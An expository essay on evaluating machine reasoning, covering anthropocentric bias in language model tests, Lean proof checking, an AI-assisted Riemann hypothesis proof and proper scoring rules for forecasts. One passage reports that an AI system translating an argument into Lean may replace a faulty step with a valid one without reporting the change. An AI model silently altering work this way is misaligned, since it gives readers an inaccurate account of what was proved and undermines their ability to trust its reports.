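Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two biases that make people underrate language models. One is treating every failure as a lack of ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. People did better, but they had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than people had faced.

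This defence could excuse any failure, so it is worthless unless it leads to a prediction that can be tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that models which were good at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when the puzzle used a shuffled alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models of that time did badly without a program to help. Whether counting is part of the ability or incidental to it is partly a matter of definition. But Webb's explanation can be tested, because if it is right, models that get help with counting should solve the puzzles.

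The other bias is to dismiss a machine's success because the machine didn't reach it in the human way. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. A machine with a general method would be able to add, however odd the method was, but one that had memorised a giant table of sums would not really be able to add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

We can tell these machines apart by testing them on large numbers, without considering how people add. A computer can easily store a table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000, which has a million entries, but no computer could hold the roughly 10⁴⁰ entries needed for every pair of 20-digit numbers. A machine that gets random 20-digit sums right must therefore be using a method that extends to new cases.

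Neel Nanda and colleagues found a real example in a small network they had trained on some of the sums in a kind of clock arithmetic. The network eventually answered the remaining sums correctly too. The researchers looked inside it and found that it turned each number into a rotation round a circle and combined the rotations. Schools don't usually teach addition this way, but the method works for clock arithmetic. For a while, memorised answers interfered with this general method, so the network's scores understated its ability.

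If the definition of an ability includes the way humans carry it out, no machine can have it, and experiments become pointless. Someone might object that human thought is the right standard for language models, since they learnt from human writing and people are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to begin by looking for human abilities, but researchers can do this without requiring a machine to carry them out as humans do.

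### When raters have opinions about the author

Scoring an argument is harder than scoring a sum because the rater has to judge how good the reasoning is. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students in China to score the logic of two passages on the same topic, one written by a student and the other by a Baidu chatbot. The researchers didn't reveal which was which, but about 90 per cent of the students guessed correctly. About 54 per cent scored the human passage higher, and 25 per cent the AI passage. Those who preferred the AI passage praised its clear and coherent logic, while those who preferred the human one complained that the AI passage contained no real reasoning.

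In a second test, 233 students also filled in a questionnaire about AI. Of the five attitudes it measured, their opinion of AI's logic was most strongly linked to how they scored the two passages. The researchers conclude that what people already believed about AI influenced their judgement of the argument.

This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. It used only one pair of passages, and the AI passage cited research that didn't exist, so a low score may have been fair. The averages Cun and colleagues report also point in the opposite direction. Students who scored the AI passage higher had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 on a six-point scale) than those who scored it lower (3.76), though the columns may be mislabelled. A better experiment would give everyone the same passage and tell half of them that a person had written it.

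### Checking a proof without understanding it

For deduction, people can avoid raters altogether by using a proof assistant, which checks each step for them. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. Here is the coin argument in Lean:

```
theorem coin (heads tails : Prop)
    (h1 : heads ∨ tails) (h2 : ¬heads) : tails :=
  h1.elim (fun h => absurd h h2) (fun t => t)
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two statements, "heads" and "tails". The second gives the premises, h1 (heads or tails) and h2 (not heads), with the conclusion after the last colon. The third is the proof, which takes the two cases of h1 in turn. If the coin landed heads, this contradicts h2, and "absurd" derives any conclusion from a contradiction. If it landed tails, that is already the conclusion.

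Lean treats a statement as a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an object in that category. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, much as it is for the intuitionists. To check the third line, Lean therefore only has to confirm that h1 is a proof of an "or" statement, that the first function turns a proof of "heads" into a proof of "tails", and that the second turns a proof of "tails" into a proof of "tails". If someone changed the conclusion to "heads", the second function would have to turn a proof of "tails" into a proof of "heads". Nothing in the premises makes that possible, so Lean would reject the proof.

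Carroll's Achilles kept writing down rules as extra premises, and the Tortoise never applied any of them. Lean's programmers avoided this by building the rules into the program as operations it carries out.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof in Lean has to pass through a small program called the kernel, which decides whether to accept it. Lean also contains much larger programs that help people find and write proofs, but mistakes in those do no harm as long as the kernel catches the faulty proofs that result. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether it came from a student, a lucky guess or an alien with concepts unknown to humans. The formal language fixes what each line claims, so no one needs a principle of charity to work out what the author meant.

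### What people still have to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version also allows a, b and c to be 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

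Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A slip that made the statement easier would be worse. If someone accidentally restricted n to numbers that are both above 3 and below 3, the statement would have a very short proof that showed nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. Such slips are hard to spot in a long statement. The company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also found that in about 38 of the 290 AI-written papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

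People also have to check the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, but an author could add another, even the theorem she was supposed to prove. Lean also lets an unfinished proof use the placeholder "sorry" to fill any gap. Abramov (2025) shows in *The Math Is Haunted* how it "proves" that 2 = 2 with no argument. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, so a reader can detect both tricks. The list also shows whether a proof might rely on the law of excluded middle, which Lean derives using one of the standard axioms. The proof about the coin uses none of the three standard axioms.

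Finally, the checker might have a bug. In July 2026 Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, because of a bug in its kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that his team produced a fix within an hour of learning about it. Mathematicians usually guard against such errors by running a second checker written by someone else. In this case, an out-of-date copy of the second checker also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

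Soon afterwards, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where a separate checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared using a separate checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that the second checker caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although the AI had searched for those mistakes and nobody had encountered them in a real proof.

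Lean now comes with a proof checker called con-leche, which Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whatever con-leche accepts has been proved consistent, provided that set theory is. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so the defence is circular, as every defence of a basic rule seems to be. But a fault in the kernel is harder to exploit than it would be if the kernel were the only checker, because the fault would also have to let through a mistaken proof about con-leche.

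A certificate covers only the formal proof, not any explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof OpenAI published about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written proof it accompanied. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean may replace a faulty step with a valid one without reporting the change. The theorem is then true, but readers of the written version may be studying an argument that fails.

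### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how the prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros except the negative even numbers lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

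The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The formal statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, rather than from Alpöge or Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described it in 2025, so specialists had examined it before this proof existed. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

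Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports from his own checks that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second checker accepted all of the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to read the first version and about two weeks to read the second, though understanding a line is much harder than reading it.

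Mathematicians are a long way from understanding the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked, by how well people had digested them, three results announced on the same day, and put this one last. Torres (2026) reported other reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge said he had released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

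Two months earlier, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had argued in *After Math* that the word "proof" covers two things. A logical proof is one that a machine can check, and it provides certainty. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first having some ideas that others could share. They were writing about OpenAI's result on fluid flow, which they called an answer but not yet a solution.

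Their distinction explains the mixed reactions to the Riemann proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Masullo's draft was in ordinary mathematical prose and was easier to read, but it was much harder to rely on, because readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

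### Whether the standard is universal or only ours

The Riemann proof shows that an AI system can meet a human standard in a way that no human can follow. But people wrote Lean's rules, and Claude learnt mathematics from human writing, so the proof doesn't show that a very different mind with no human teachers would have chosen the same standard.

Comparing Lean's rules with human alternatives helps a little. Lean uses type theory, while most mathematicians learn to base their subject on set theory. Bertrand Russell and Ernst Zermelo developed these approaches separately in the 1900s, after Russell had found a paradox about sets. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a 1997 result that lets mathematicians translate proofs from set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and back again if they add some assumptions about very large sets. So the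 theorems don't depend on the details of one set of rules. But both sets of rules came from the same civilisation, partly as responses to the same paradox.

An alien with a copy of Lean's rules could build its own proof checker and would get the same verdict on any proof, whatever it thought of the rules. In the same way, a person who never plays chess can check that a game was legal.

Some consequences of the Riemann hypothesis can also be tested without any rulebook. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, that estimate can't be off by more than about 550, and it is off by 130. Any creature that counts separate things could check the number of primes with pebbles, because a number greater than one is prime if that many pebbles can't be arranged in two or more equal rows of at least two. Counting can't prove the hypothesis,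 which covers infinitely many numbers, but its consequences for pebbles don't depend on who proves it.

### Scoring predictions

No proof-checking kernel can certify an induction, because the evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion. People can only wait and see what happens. They also need a way to score forecasts given as probabilities, since a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is not simply right or wrong.

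The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple score in 1950. Write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(p − outcome)²

and lower is better. Suppose a person and a system whose workings nobody understands both forecast rain for four days.

| | Person's forecast | Score | System's forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
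| Monday, rain | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Tuesday, dry | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Wednesday, rain | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Thursday, dry | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.125 | | 0.113 |

The system scores slightly better than the person, despite a poor score on Thursday, and both beat someone who says 50 per cent every day and so always scores 0.25. Four days are far too few to show which is the better forecaster. If the system had said 70 per cent on Thursday, the person would have scored better overall.

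The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster is 70 per cent confident of rain and announces some probability r. The score that she should expect is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21

If a forecaster believes an event is 70 per cent likely, her expected squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when she reports 70 per cent. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, it rises to 0.30. Without the squares, her expected error would be 0.42 if she said 70 per cent and only 0.30 if she said 100 per cent. So scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome, which is good enough for meta-induction's guarantee, would reward her for overstating her confidence.

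There are many proper rules, and they can disagree about which forecaster is better. Another proper rule, the logarithmic rule, scores a forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose that over ten days Ann gives 99 per cent to what happens on nine of them and 0.1 per cent on the tenth, while Ben gives 60 per cent to what happens every day. Lower scores are better under both rules. Ann wins on the average Brier score, with 0.10 to Ben's 0.16, but Ben wins on the average logarithmic score, with 0.51 to Ann's 0.70. The logarithmic rule penalises near-certainty in a falsehood much more severely, so the choice of rule depends on how much harm such a mistake would do. Both rules reward honesty, and both give a perfect score to a forecaster who is certain of the truth every time.

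### What a good score leaves open

Scores also depend on which questions are chosen. A forecaster who predicts only that the sun will rise gets a nearly perfect score, so a comparison is fair only if both sides answer the same questions. If people choose them, they will tend to ask about things they have words for, such as rain, prices and illnesses. A mind that had noticed a weather pattern that humans have no concept of would get credit for it only if it helped answer those questions. One remedy is to let each side propose events for both to forecast, as long as both can tell whether an event has happened. This would work for an alien's pattern if the alien's instruments could show people when it occurred, as a camera can show them ultraviolet light.

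A good record also doesn't guarantee future success. Hume's problem of induction applies to the forecaster as much as to the weather, and the no-free-lunch theorems describe worlds in which the best record so far is no guide to future performance. When people can follow a forecaster's reasoning, they can sometimes see that it depends on something that is about to change. For example, it might predict rain from a river gauge that engineers are going to move. With an opaque system, people may discover the problem only when its scores get worse.

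People look up a forecaster's record only because they want to rely on forecasts that nobody can score yet. But they can accept a proof by Claude that Lean has checked without trusting Claude's next one, and if the next one is faulty, Lean's kernel should reject it.
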